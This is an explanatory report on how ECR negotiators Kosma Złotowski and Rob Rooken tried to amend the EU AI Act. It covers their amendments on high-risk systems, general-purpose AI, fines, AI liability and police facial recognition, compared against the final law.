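# Kosma Złotowski and Rob Rooken: the European Conservatives and Reformists' negotiators on the EU AI Act

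## Who were Złotowski and Rooken, and what could they decide?

Kosma Złotowski of Poland and Rob Rooken of the Netherlands negotiated the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR Group), a right-wing group in the European Parliament whose national parties often vote differently from one another. Two of the Parliament's committees jointly led the work on the Act: IMCO, which handles the single market and consumer protection, and LIBE, which handles civil liberties, policing and migration. Each political group sent members, called shadow rapporteurs, to follow the Act in these committees. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, lists twelve of them. Złotowski was the ECR Group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO and Rooken in LIBE.

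The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices outright. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, these were subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places (identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database). The next category is high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, and systems for listed fields such as law enforcement. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data, testing, human oversight and cybersecurity. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes are lighter and chiefly require telling people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no new duties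 for spam filters and most other software. As Madiega explains, the final law also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses, and stricter ones for those powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

### Two careers

Złotowski comes from Bydgoszcz in northern Poland, where he was mayor in 1994–95, and he sat in both chambers of the Polish parliament before becoming an MEP. His party, the national-conservative Law and Justice, governed Poland from 2015 until December 2023, a period that included most of the AI Act's negotiation. He was re-elected to the European Parliament in June 2024. A month later, MEPs elected him as one of the Parliament's five Quaestors, who handle administrative matters that affect MEPs directly. He fell short of a majority in the first ballot and beat a Hungarian rival by 335 votes to 130 in the second, according to the European Parliament's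 *Parliament’s new Bureau elected* (2024).

That post lasts two and a half years, and he still held it in November 2026. His official profile, the European Parliament's *Kosma Złotowski*, then listed him as a full member of the transport committee and a substitute in IMCO and three other committees. He no longer leads for his group on AI. The AI omnibus is the 2026 law that simplifies the AI Act and delays some of its duties. When the Parliament took it up, the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push* quoted Piotr Müller as the IMCO shadow rapporteur.

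Of the two, Rooken had the background in technology. He had worked as a web designer and founded an internet company, XOIP, which he sold to the Italian provider Tiscali in 2001 and later bought back. He entered the Parliament in July 2019 as the third candidate on the list of Forum for Democracy, a Dutch far-right party. The party split in December 2020 over its leader Thierry Baudet's failure to deal with antisemitism in its youth wing. Two of its politicians, Joost Eerdmans and Annabel Nanninga, left and founded JA21, and Rooken joined them.

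In August 2023 Rooken and a fellow MEP, Rob Roos, resigned from JA21 together with four provincial politicians. Their open letter criticised the party's structure as undemocratic and objected to Nanninga holding several offices, as DutchNews.nl's *Right-wing party JA21 hit by walkout as election campaign begins* (2023) reported. Both men kept their seats, and EU Monitor's *R.J. (Rob) Rooken* describes Rooken as an independent aligned with the ECR Group. One of the group's two negotiators therefore had no national party during the last months of negotiation on the AI Act. Rooken did not stand in the 2024 election and left the Parliament that July.

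Rooken is easy to confuse with Roos, who shared his first name, party and group and also worked on this law. But Roos was shadow rapporteur for the opinion of the industry committee, which advised the two lead committees. Parltrack's *Activities of Robert ROOS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 26 amendments of his own.

### The group behind them

For most of the 2019–2024 term, the ECR Group held between sixty and seventy of the Parliament's 705 seats. Law and Justice had by far the largest delegation. The other parties included Brothers of Italy, Spain's Vox, the Sweden Democrats, the Czech Civic Democrats, the New Flemish Alliance and JA21, which had three MEPs until the walkout left it with one.

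These parties could easily disagree on a digital law. Law and Justice was in government until late 2023, and Brothers of Italy from October 2022. Their ministers sat in the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws with the Parliament, and were responsible at home for the police and industrial policy. JA21 was a small opposition party with three seats in the Dutch lower house. A party that runs an interior ministry and a party that distrusts the government probably wouldn't always agree on police technology, though this is an inference from their situations and doesn't establish how any of them voted.

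The group also had no means of compelling its members. Rule 2 of the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) gives MEPs a free mandate and forbids binding instructions from anyone. In a roll-call vote on an unrelated matter on 22 November 2023, the only ECR members recorded as abstaining were Rooken, Roos and Michiel Hoogeveen, the one MEP who had stayed in JA21 (European Parliament, 2023). The three had made up JA21's delegation before the walkout three months earlier, and here they voted alike and differently from the rest of their group. One vote is thin evidence of a habit, but it is a reason not to infer "the ECR position" from how any single delegation acts.

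### What a shadow rapporteur does

When the Commission proposes a law, the political groups on the responsible committee bid to lead on it, using points that reflect their share of seats. The winning group names the rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report and acts as the Parliament's main negotiator. The other groups can then appoint shadow rapporteurs to watch the rapporteur and bargain for their own side. In *Top-down or bottom-up?* (2020), Häge and Ringe studied how groups fill these posts, using data from the 2009–2014 Parliament and interviews with MEPs and staff from nearly all the groups. They found that MEPs mostly volunteer for subjects that interest them, and that group leaders in the committee step in mainly to settle competing claims.

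Złotowski's and Rooken's amendments would be a fair guide to what the ECR Group wanted if leaders picked shadow rapporteurs for their loyalty to the group's average view. If MEPs pick themselves, the amendments are better evidence of what each man wanted. The study covers an earlier Parliament and does not deal with the AI Act, so it cannot settle how these two got the job. Złotowski became a shadow rapporteur before Rooken did. An early parliamentary briefing, also called *Artificial intelligence act*, names him in that role when IMCO alone was provisionally in charge and LIBE had no negotiators on the file.

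After the rapporteur publishes a draft report, MEPs table amendments to the Commission's text. Shadow rapporteurs usually table the ones that matter most to them or their group. A large law attracts too many amendments to handle one by one, and IMCO and LIBE faced about 3,000 on the AI Act. The rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs therefore meet to go through the law article by article and try to merge competing amendments into compromise texts that enough groups can accept. A compromise text may include an amendment in full, keep only a phrase from it, or leave it out.

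Before each vote, the shadow rapporteur recommends to the group whether to support the result. Few colleagues will have read the whole text, so this advice matters. Häge and Ringe cite earlier research that found that rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs shape their colleagues' votes by how they present a law's content and consequences. Once the full Parliament has a position, it negotiates the final text with the Council and the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Shadow rapporteurs may join the Parliament's team, which the rapporteur leads.

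Złotowski and Rooken had no veto. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew. Their *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) was the first version of the Parliament's text, and everyone else had to react to it. They could also do without the ECR Group, because their two groups and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) together held well over half the seats. A shadow rapporteur from a smaller group got a change into the text by persuading the rapporteurs or finding allies among the other shadows. Such alliances can be strong. Häge and Ringe mention a case in which a coalition of shadow rapporteurs sidelined an uncooperative rapporteur during talks with the Council. But Złotowski and Rooken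 were two of fourteen negotiators, including the rapporteurs, and neither could commit even the ECR Group's own members to vote for what he had agreed.

### From proposal to law

The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an online history of the file, supplies most of the dates that matter for the two men's work.

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 20 April 2022: Benifei and Tudorache complete their draft report.
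- 30 June 2022: IMCO and LIBE debate the amendments.
- December 2022: the Council adopts its own position.
- 11 May 2023: IMCO and LIBE vote on the compromise text.
- June 2023: the full Parliament adopts its negotiating position and the trilogues start.
- 9 December 2023: the negotiators reach a provisional agreement.
- 13 March 2024: the Parliament adopts the final text.
- 21 May 2024: the Council gives its approval.
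- 12 July 2024: the EU publishes the Act in its Official Journal.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

### Reading the record

The amendments are the best evidence of what each man wanted, because they are specific and each man put his name to them before the bargaining began. They are easiest to find on Parltrack, an independent website that sorts the Parliament's data by MEP. Parltrack's *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 27 amendments, one speech in plenary and his role as shadow rapporteur. Parltrack's *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists about ten times as many amendments. The two totals are not directly comparable, because all of Rooken's amendments went to the lead committees, whereas Złotowski's total includes a batch he tabled in May 2022 in the transport committee, which only gave an opinion. An MEP who proposes the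 same change in two committees can be counted twice.

The plain text of these lists also needs careful reading, because it runs the words an MEP deleted together with the words he added. One of Złotowski's amendments on human oversight reads "natural persons canmay, when appropriate, oversee their functioning". He had replaced "can" with "may, when appropriate,", which turns a requirement into something closer to an option. Where an MEP only deleted words, the plain text may show no change at all. Rooken's amendment on military AI, for example, appears as the Commission's own sentence, which exempts systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". He must have deleted something, or there would be no amendment. If he deleted "exclusively", he wanted a wider exemption that would also cover systems with civilian uses, but the list alone does not show what he deleted.

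A listing under one man's name also does not prove that he acted alone. Several MEPs, from one group or more, can sign the same amendment, and a signature does not show who drafted the text. The Parliament's own amendment documents solve most of these problems. They print the Commission's wording and the proposed wording in two columns, with the signatories' names above. Any claim about exact wording or about who signed together has to rest on these documents. Parltrack is good enough for the broad direction of an amendment, such as the deletion of an entire exception.

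Much less is public about the bargaining that followed. The news service Agence Europe covered the main committee debates, and its reports quote the rapporteurs and a few members of the larger groups. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reports that Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the EPP asked for caution and clearer definitions in the May 2022 debate. Its *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, on the debate that June, quotes Voss and Petar Vitanov of the S&D. Neither report quotes Złotowski or Rooken. By May 2023, after what Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* called "long months of internal negotiations", the groups had a common text on everything except the ban on biometric identification, which went to a separate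 vote. There is no record of who gave way to whom in those months.

The fullest account of the two men's influence is the ECR Group's own statement, *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, published on the day of the committee vote. It lists two of the group's ideas as part of the compromise: regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised spaces where companies can test AI before they sell it, and help for small and medium-sized firms. Both are in the text, but the Commission had already proposed sandboxes and support for small providers in 2021, as Madiega notes, and most of the MEPs who raised sandboxes in the June 2022 debate supported their role in developing AI. Złotowski may well have improved the details, but his group did not have to win support for the idea. The statement credits Rooken with no particular change. It quotes him saying that AI is developing very fast, that people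 probably underestimate its impact, and that the Parliament "has made an effort to protect the fundamental rights of EU citizens".

The trilogues are even less well documented. The Parliament's history of the file lists the months in which the negotiators met (June, July, September, October and December 2023) and the terms of the deal, but not what any shadow rapporteur said. One can compare an amendment with the final law, but a match does not prove that the amendment was the cause, since on most disputed points other groups, and sometimes the Council, were asking for much the same thing.

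## What did Złotowski want to change for companies and for general-purpose AI?

Złotowski tabled amendments in the legal affairs committee in March 2022, in the transport committee in May, and in IMCO and LIBE in June. Many of the 272 amendments on Parltrack therefore appear two or three times in nearly the same words. The first two committees only gave opinions, so tabling an amendment again in June shows that he wanted it in the Parliament's own text. The amendments he didn't table again probably mattered less to him or had less chance of being adopted.

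Most of his changes for companies would either shrink the high-risk category or loosen the duties that come with it. A few would make the rules stricter. For example, he wanted to add insurance pricing, underwriting and claims assessment to the high-risk list, and to make public authorities register each use of an AI system.

### Which systems count as high-risk

In the Commission's 2021 draft, a stand-alone system was high-risk if its intended use appeared in Annex III, a list covering fields such as recruitment, credit and policing. Nobody had to show that the particular system was dangerous. Under Złotowski's amendment 1441, a listed system would count as high-risk only if it also posed a risk of harm to physical health and safety or to human rights. This condition is easy to meet, because the amendment sets no minimum for how severe or likely the harm must be, and few systems on the list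 carry no risk at all. The amendment also doesn't say who decides whether a system poses such a risk, so in practice the company selling it would have made the first judgment.

Amendment 1444, which he tabled in all three committees, went much further. It would have removed high-risk status from any system whose output is a recommendation that a person must convert into a decision, and from systems that don't lead to autonomous decisions or actions. The exemption covered AI in regulated products as well as systems under Annex III. Software that marks a suspected tumour on a scan and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor would probably have qualified.

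A company might sell software that ranks job applicants. The software reads 800 CVs and gives the recruiter a top five, and the recruiter decides whom to interview. It is high-risk under the Commission's draft, because Annex III lists the screening of applications. It would probably stay high-risk under amendment 1441 alone, since a biased ranking can discriminate. Under amendment 1444 it would no longer be high-risk, because the recruiter makes the decision, even if the recruiter never looks beyond the top five.

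The final Act also has an exemption, but a narrower one. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the provision, a listed system escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews the matter;
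- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people. The ranking software profiles applicants because it evaluates their abilities from their personal data, so it remains high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss almost exactly this product. The system in the Commission's example is high-risk even though recruiters can override its ranking, because its scores are "a primary input for decision-making". A company therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to sign off. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format, or sorts degrees into standard categories, can qualify as preparatory.

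Złotowski and the legislators agreed that the Commission's list covered too much, but they disagreed about what makes a system harmless. He would have exempted systems where a person formally takes the decision, while the final Act exempts systems that don't influence the decision. His test is easier to apply, but it would have removed much of what Annex III covers, because most commercial software for hiring or lending has a person at the end of the process. A company that relies on the final Act's exemption must also document its reasoning and register the system.

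### Duties for systems that stayed in the category

The Commission's draft required companies selling high-risk systems to find the risks and reduce them "as far as possible". Amendment 1620 replaced this with as far as "commercially reasonable and technologically feasible". If a company could halve its software's errors for older applicants only by doubling its development costs, the draft would have required the change, but Złotowski's text would have let the company argue that the cost was unreasonable. Another amendment, 1607, let companies weigh the remaining risk against the benefits they expected from the system, without specifying whose benefits. With software that ranks job applicants, for example, the employer saves time but the applicants are harmed by its mistakes. The final Act kept only the technical limit, requiring companies to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible".

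In the transport committee, Złotowski proposed requiring human oversight only where it has a "proven added value" for health, safety and fundamental rights, shown by more accurate results. This makes some sense for machines that act faster than people can, since a driver who overrides automatic braking may cause a crash. But accuracy is a narrow measure, because a supervisor may catch a rare, serious error without changing average accuracy much. The proposal also fits oddly with the exemption for recommendations in amendment 1444. Together, they would exempt a system from the high-risk rules if it left the decision to a person, while a system that acted alone would stay under those rules but need human oversight only if someone could prove the oversight's value. In IMCO and LIBE he kept the condition only in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but aren't binding.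 The final Act requires human oversight for every high-risk system.

Several amendments limited what outsiders could learn about a system. Amendment 1769 replaced the duty to build in automatic event logs with a looser duty to take "appropriate" measures for monitoring. Amendments 3260 and 3262 let companies leave confidential information and trade secrets out of the technical documentation on how they designed and developed a system. Companies understandably want to protect this information, but the authorities and certifiers who check the system receive that documentation, and the design choices are much of what they need to check.

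In amendment 2681, Złotowski proposed giving authorities "sufficient" rather than "full" access to testing data. It is unclear whether he also wanted to remove their access to source code. Amendment 2691 adds a duty on companies to provide facilities for testing, but Parltrack does not mark deletions, so testing could either replace access to source code or be offered alongside it. The final Act allows access to source code only when tests and documents have proved insufficient.

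Złotowski's two main amendments on sandboxes in the lead committees add no words to the Commission's text, so they can only have removed some. This is surprising, because the ECR Group presented the sandboxes as one of its contributions. The final Act, unlike the Commission's draft, obliges every member state to set up at least one sandbox or join another state's, but Złotowski's amendments don't include that obligation.

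### Fines

In the legal affairs committee, Złotowski proposed halving all three of the Commission's ceilings for fines on companies. For breaches of the bans and of the rules on training data, the maximum would have fallen from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The final Act went up instead for banned practices, to €35 million or 7%, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentages decide the maximum in every case:

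| Breach | Commission's draft | Złotowski | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a banned practice | €120 million | €60 million | €140 million |
| Breaking most other duties | €80 million | €40 million | €60 million |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €40 million | €20 million | €20 million |

The legislators raised the most visible fine and lowered the others. They also moved breaches of the data rules out of the top band, so the same firm's maximum fine for poor training data is €60 million, the figure Złotowski proposed. This is weak evidence of his influence, because he did not table the lower ceilings again in IMCO and LIBE, the committees where the Parliament wrote its text.

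He did repeat a ban on double punishment. Under amendment 2822, an operator fined under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, could receive no further penalty under the AI Act. This is fair where both fines punish the same conduct, but the amendment was not limited to such cases. Read literally, a €1 million fine for a badly kept customer database could have shielded the firm from a €120 million fine for using a banned AI system. The final Act makes an earlier fine for the same conduct a factor in setting the new one.

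### General-purpose AI

Złotowski took up general-purpose AI before the rapporteurs did. Their April 2022 draft report had no amendments on the subject, according to Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy.

Złotowski's approach rests on a system's intended purpose. A system is on the high-risk list because of what its maker intends it for, and under amendment 966 a general-purpose system has no intended purpose. Under a new Article 52a, proposed in amendment 2284, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring that system under the Act. Anyone who put it to a regulated use, sold it for one under their own name, or built it into a product with a regulated use would become its "provider", the party that carries the main duties. It would make no difference whether the system was open source.

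The article was probably not his own invention. The Slovenian presidency of the Council had circulated a nearly identical Article 52a in November 2021.

If a bank uses an AI laboratory's language model to score loan applicants, the laboratory has no duties under Article 52a, because it sold the model without an intended purpose. The bank becomes the provider because it chose a listed use, credit scoring. It must then show that the training data are suitable, document how the system works and test it for bias. But the laboratory chose the data and trained the model, and the bank may not have access to the data or the model's internal workings.

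To address this difficulty, Złotowski proposed a new recital, 70a. It says that suppliers of general-purpose AI "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that build on their systems, and that the two sides may agree in writing on what help the supplier will give. A large bank might negotiate good terms, but a small lender would probably have to accept whatever the supplier offered. The recital would give it no rights it could enforce.

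His other amendments could also have freed the bank from high-risk duties. Amendment 3130 would have taken low-value loans for movable goods off the high-risk list, so scoring a customer who wants to buy a washing machine on credit would no longer have counted as high-risk. For larger loans, the bank could have avoided the duties under amendment 1444 by having an employee approve each recommendation. Neither the laboratory nor the bank would then have had high-risk duties, although the bank would still have used the same model to score the applicant.

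He tabled all these amendments before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He named generative AI in his proposed definition of an AI system, but the amendments cannot show whether he still thought the makers of large models should be free of duties once hundreds of millions of people were using them.

The Parliament took the opposite approach. Article 28b of its June 2023 text required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data, document the model and register it in an EU database. Open Future notes that the committees' report, on which that text was based, applied the same obligations to open-source foundation models as to other foundation models.

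The final Act also puts duties on the model's maker, in a separate chapter that the Council and the Parliament added to the Commission's proposal, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The laboratory in the example must write technical documentation, tell the bank what it needs to know about the model's abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The duties are lighter for open-source models. If the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk, the laboratory must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

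A code of practice sets out the details. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one commitment, which requires a company to decide who inside it oversees systemic risk, who owns that risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. A laboratory would have had no such obligation under Article 52a.

As in Złotowski's model, the bank is still a provider under the final Act and its credit scoring is still high-risk. Under another of his amendments, 2031, anyone who changed a system's intended purpose in a way that made it high-risk would become its new provider, and Article 25 of the final Act has the same rule. The written agreement also remains, but as an obligation. Under the July 2026 law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supplier of a model for a high-risk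 system will have to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide, or risk a fine. For listed uses such as credit scoring, the obligation applies from 2 December 2027.

### Was he right?

The best argument for Złotowski's approach is that harm depends on use. A laboratory cannot foresee every product that others will build on its model, and a rule for the model itself may burden thousands of harmless uses to reach a few dangerous ones. A bank that uses the model to assess loans knows its customers, its loan criteria and what happens after a refusal.

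A second argument is the cost of compliance. Mills reports that the Commission estimated the added cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A large manufacturer would hardly notice this, but a start-up with five such products would pay roughly €119,000 to €202,000, possibly before its first sale. Halving the fines would have done little for such a firm. Narrowing the high-risk category would have helped it a good deal, though it would also have helped the large manufacturer. Złotowski's amendments rarely distinguish between small and large companies.

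His case against duplicate rules was stronger. The EU already supervised cars, medical devices and banks in detail. The Commission's draft let banks include the AI Act's risk management in their existing procedures, and amendment 1668 extended this to every system for which EU law already requires a specific risk assessment. Companies would have done one assessment instead of two, with no obvious loss of protection as long as the existing one covered the same risks. The final Act has a similar provision. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the 2026 law, legislators then went further and added powers to limit overlapping duties where product law protects people equally well.

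The exemption for recommendations is much harder to defend. The European Commission's guidelines describe background-check software where a person formally reviews each file but the risk score largely determines who advances. Under amendment 1444, the software's maker would have had none of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the applicant would have depended on a reviewer who had little reason to doubt the score.

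Under Article 52a, if a model had a flaw from its training, every company that built on it would have had to discover the flaw separately, and the one company that could repair it at the source would have had no duty to look for it. Some dangers also don't depend on a listed use such as hiring or lending. Nobody would have had to test, for example, whether a model could help people break into computer networks. For these reasons, the final Act's division of duties between the laboratory that trains a model and the bank that uses it looks better than Złotowski's, even if he is right that most harm arises in use.

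Some of his other proposals have counterparts in the final Act. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, in almost the words he used in the legal affairs and transport committees. Others wanted this too, and the Parliament's text of June 2023 and the Council's position contained similar exemptions. The Act also leaves systems for detecting financial fraud out of the credit-scoring category, as he had wanted. His attempt to delete the Commission's power to write its own technical specifications failed. The ECR Group took up some of these issues again in June 2026, when it proposed a clearer research exemption and a high-risk test tied to a real safety function, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*.

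### The AI Liability Directive

One defence of light duties is that courts can deal with harm afterwards. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made that easier. A person suing over harm from an AI system often cannot show what went wrong inside it. Under the proposal, a judge could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output.

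Złotowski was the rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on the AI liability directive. By February 2025, when the Commission was already planning to withdraw the proposal, he had announced that he "rejects the text" as a whole, and he repeated this in committee on 18 February, as Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reports. IMCO nevertheless kept to its schedule with a rapporteur who wanted the proposal rejected, a situation that Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* called "singular".

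His position is consistent with his amendments to the AI Act. Amendment 1878 made providers responsible for a system after its sale only if they had actual control over it, and amendment 2041 made users solely responsible for any use that departed from the instructions. People harmed by AI could still sue under national law and the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software. But he had tried to reduce companies' obligations before they sold a system, and he now opposed making it easier to hold them liable afterwards. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025.

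## Did the two negotiators support police use of facial recognition?

Rooken opposed police use of facial recognition and tried to ban remote facial recognition in public places without exceptions. Złotowski would have let police use live facial recognition to find missing people and prevent imminent threats, but apparently not to look for suspects. It is harder to say where the ECR Group as a whole stood, because its negotiators disagreed.

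Both men were amending Article 5(1)(d) of the Commission's draft. It banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as station cameras that compare each passing face with a watchlist. It then made three exceptions:

- **Victims:** a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children.
- **Threats:** preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
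- **Suspects:** finding, identifying or prosecuting the suspect or perpetrator of a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A member state that wanted to use any of these exceptions had to pass a law first. Police needed approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they could start the search and request it afterwards. The ban did not cover searches of recorded footage, which the draft treated as high-risk.

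### Rooken's ban

Rooken deleted the exceptions to the ban in amendments 1251, 1262 and 1270. In amendment 1236 he removed the word "real-time" from the ban, so that it would no longer be limited to live systems, and extended it to the sale of such systems. He also deleted the paragraphs on safeguards, prior approval and national opt-ins. A judge's approval was no longer needed because his text left no exceptions to approve.

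The exact reach of his ban is uncertain. Parltrack does not show whether he kept the words "for the purpose of law enforcement". Without them, the ban would also have covered a supermarket that scans customers' faces for known shoplifters. The ban also refers to systems "in publicly accessible spaces", so a police force could have argued that it could still analyse station recordings at its headquarters.

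Rooken proposed three further bans. Amendment 1291 would have stopped police from using private biometric databases, such as the one the American company Clearview AI built from photographs on the internet. Amendment 1297 would have banned emotion recognition, and amendment 1305 would have banned the use of biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as age, sex or ethnic origin. The last two bans would have applied to everyone without exceptions, so they could have prohibited an app that helps autistic people read facial expressions, or shop software that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol.

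In amendment 3072 he also added biometric categorisation to the high-risk list, probably as a fallback in case the ban he wanted failed.

The final Act contains narrower versions of some of these ideas. It bans biometric categorisation that infers sensitive traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation, and it bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It has no general ban on police use of private databases.

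Rooken held the same view a year later. When the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the ECR Group's *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations* quoted him calling on the EU to "not allow the use of facial recognition in public spaces". He hoped the Council would share the Parliament's concern about live systems and said mass surveillance of innocent citizens had to be prevented. In the same statement, Złotowski discussed consumer safety, human rights and innovation, but not biometrics.

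### Złotowski's exceptions

Złotowski proposed deleting the suspects exception three times, once in the legal affairs committee and twice in the lead committees, as amendments 1271 and 1275. Parltrack marks the whole provision as deleted each time, so a transcription error is unlikely. One of the two later amendments also appears in Parltrack's *93 Amendments of Adam BIELAN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Bielan was another Polish MEP in the ECR Group, so at least one other member of the group wanted to delete the exception.

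He left the threat exception unchanged and, in amendment 1282, added one for missing persons, in particular minors and people with medical conditions that affect their memory, communication or ability to make decisions.

His change to the victims exception, amendment 1255, is harder to interpret because he must have removed some words, but Parltrack does not show which. He may have cut "including missing children", because his new exception already covered them. If he cut "specific" instead, police could have used the exception without a particular victim in mind.

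Amendment 1389 kept each country's right to decide whether to allow live identification, but added a requirement that national rules fully comply with EU values and the main human rights texts. Amendment 1360 required police to respect the same texts when using the technology. Member states already had to respect fundamental rights when applying EU law, so these additions would have changed little.

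Together, the amendments would have let police use live facial recognition to protect people but not to catch criminals. The two purposes can overlap. If a man had killed his wife and was on his way to kill her sister, police could have searched for him under the threat exception, because he was an imminent threat as well as a suspect.

Other amendments by Złotowski were more favourable to the authorities. The Commission's draft exempted foreign public authorities that use AI under international agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. Amendment 884 would have extended this exemption to less formal cooperation and to border checks, asylum and immigration. Under it, a neighbouring country's border agency could have used facial recognition in joint work with an EU state without following the Act. The exemption in the final Act includes less formal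 cooperation but not Złotowski's addition on borders, and it applies only if the foreign authority provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

Amendment 1444, his exemption for systems that only make recommendations, mainly benefited companies but could have had a larger effect on policing. It would probably have covered software that searches recorded footage and suggests a match for an officer to confirm. The requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight would then no longer have applied to one of the most common police uses of facial recognition.

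In the transport committee, Złotowski also tabled amendment 228, which would have weakened a safeguard on biometric matches. The Commission wanted two people to check any match before anyone acted on it. The amendment would have required this only where human oversight had a proven value. He did not table it again in the lead committees.

Złotowski therefore supported police use of live facial recognition, but he changed the purposes the Commission had proposed, adding searches for missing persons and apparently removing searches for suspects. He was probably more permissive than the Commission about recorded footage, though only as a side effect of an amendment written for other reasons.

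### Two searches at a railway station

Suppose police want to use live facial recognition at a railway station to find a murder suspect and, on another day, a missing person with dementia. The table applies if the country has passed the necessary law, a judge approves, and both searches count as law enforcement. Whether the search for the missing person counts is debatable if nobody suspects a crime.

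| Text | Murder suspect | Missing person with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, 2021 | Yes | Only if police suspect a crime or the person's life is in imminent danger |
| Rooken's amendments | No | No |
| Złotowski's amendments | No, unless the suspect is an imminent threat | Yes |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | No | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The Parliament agreed with Rooken about live cameras but not about recordings. Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* reported in May 2023 that the committees' text let police search recorded footage if a judge approved beforehand. Police could have searched the previous day's recordings for the murder suspect, but not live footage from the station.

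The ban on live identification did not survive the trilogues. By November 2023 the Parliament was seriously considering limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

The final Act allows police to use live facial recognition to search for any missing person, as Złotowski had proposed. They can also search for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and for suspects of listed crimes, including murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police must normally assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval before they start. In an emergency they must request approval within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. Member states can adopt stricter rules or not allow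 live use at all.

The final Act is thus more permissive on suspects than either man wanted. Its rules on missing persons match what Złotowski asked for and go directly against Rooken's position.

### Should police have had the exceptions?

The case for the exceptions is clearest when a child has been abducted. The first hours matter most, officers cannot watch every camera in a city, and searching recordings the next day may be too late. The Commission argued in recital 19, which Parltrack reproduces, that the public interest outweighed the risks in three narrowly defined situations. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch MEP from the EPP, told The European Conservative that police needed emergency provisions to do their work effectively. A supporter could add that alternatives such as closing a station and checking everyone's papers can be more intrusive than a camera that discards every face except the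 one police are looking for.

Opponents reply that even if a judge limits the watchlist to one name, the camera must still scan the face of everyone who walks past to check their identity. *Recital 32* of the final Act supports much of this objection. It describes live identification as particularly intrusive because it can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining a demonstration. Amnesty International UK quoted its adviser Mher Hakobyan as saying that no technical or legal fix could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights.

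Another objection is that the systems make mistakes. If a system searching for one person wrongly flags one face in 10,000, it will produce about 20 false alarms a day at a station with 200,000 daily passengers. Recital 32 also warns that errors can discriminate by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. Officers can dismiss many false alarms by comparing the two photographs, and better software will produce fewer. But more accurate software would still scan people who are under no suspicion, and it would be more useful to a government that wanted to track its opponents. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP, had this danger in mind when he spoke of "an unprecedented weapon of oppression", as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reported.

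The disagreement is largely about whether the limits would last. People can reasonably accept a few exceptions if they expect judges to refuse weak requests and later governments to leave the list of crimes alone. Those who expect the list to grow will want to prevent police from installing the system at all.

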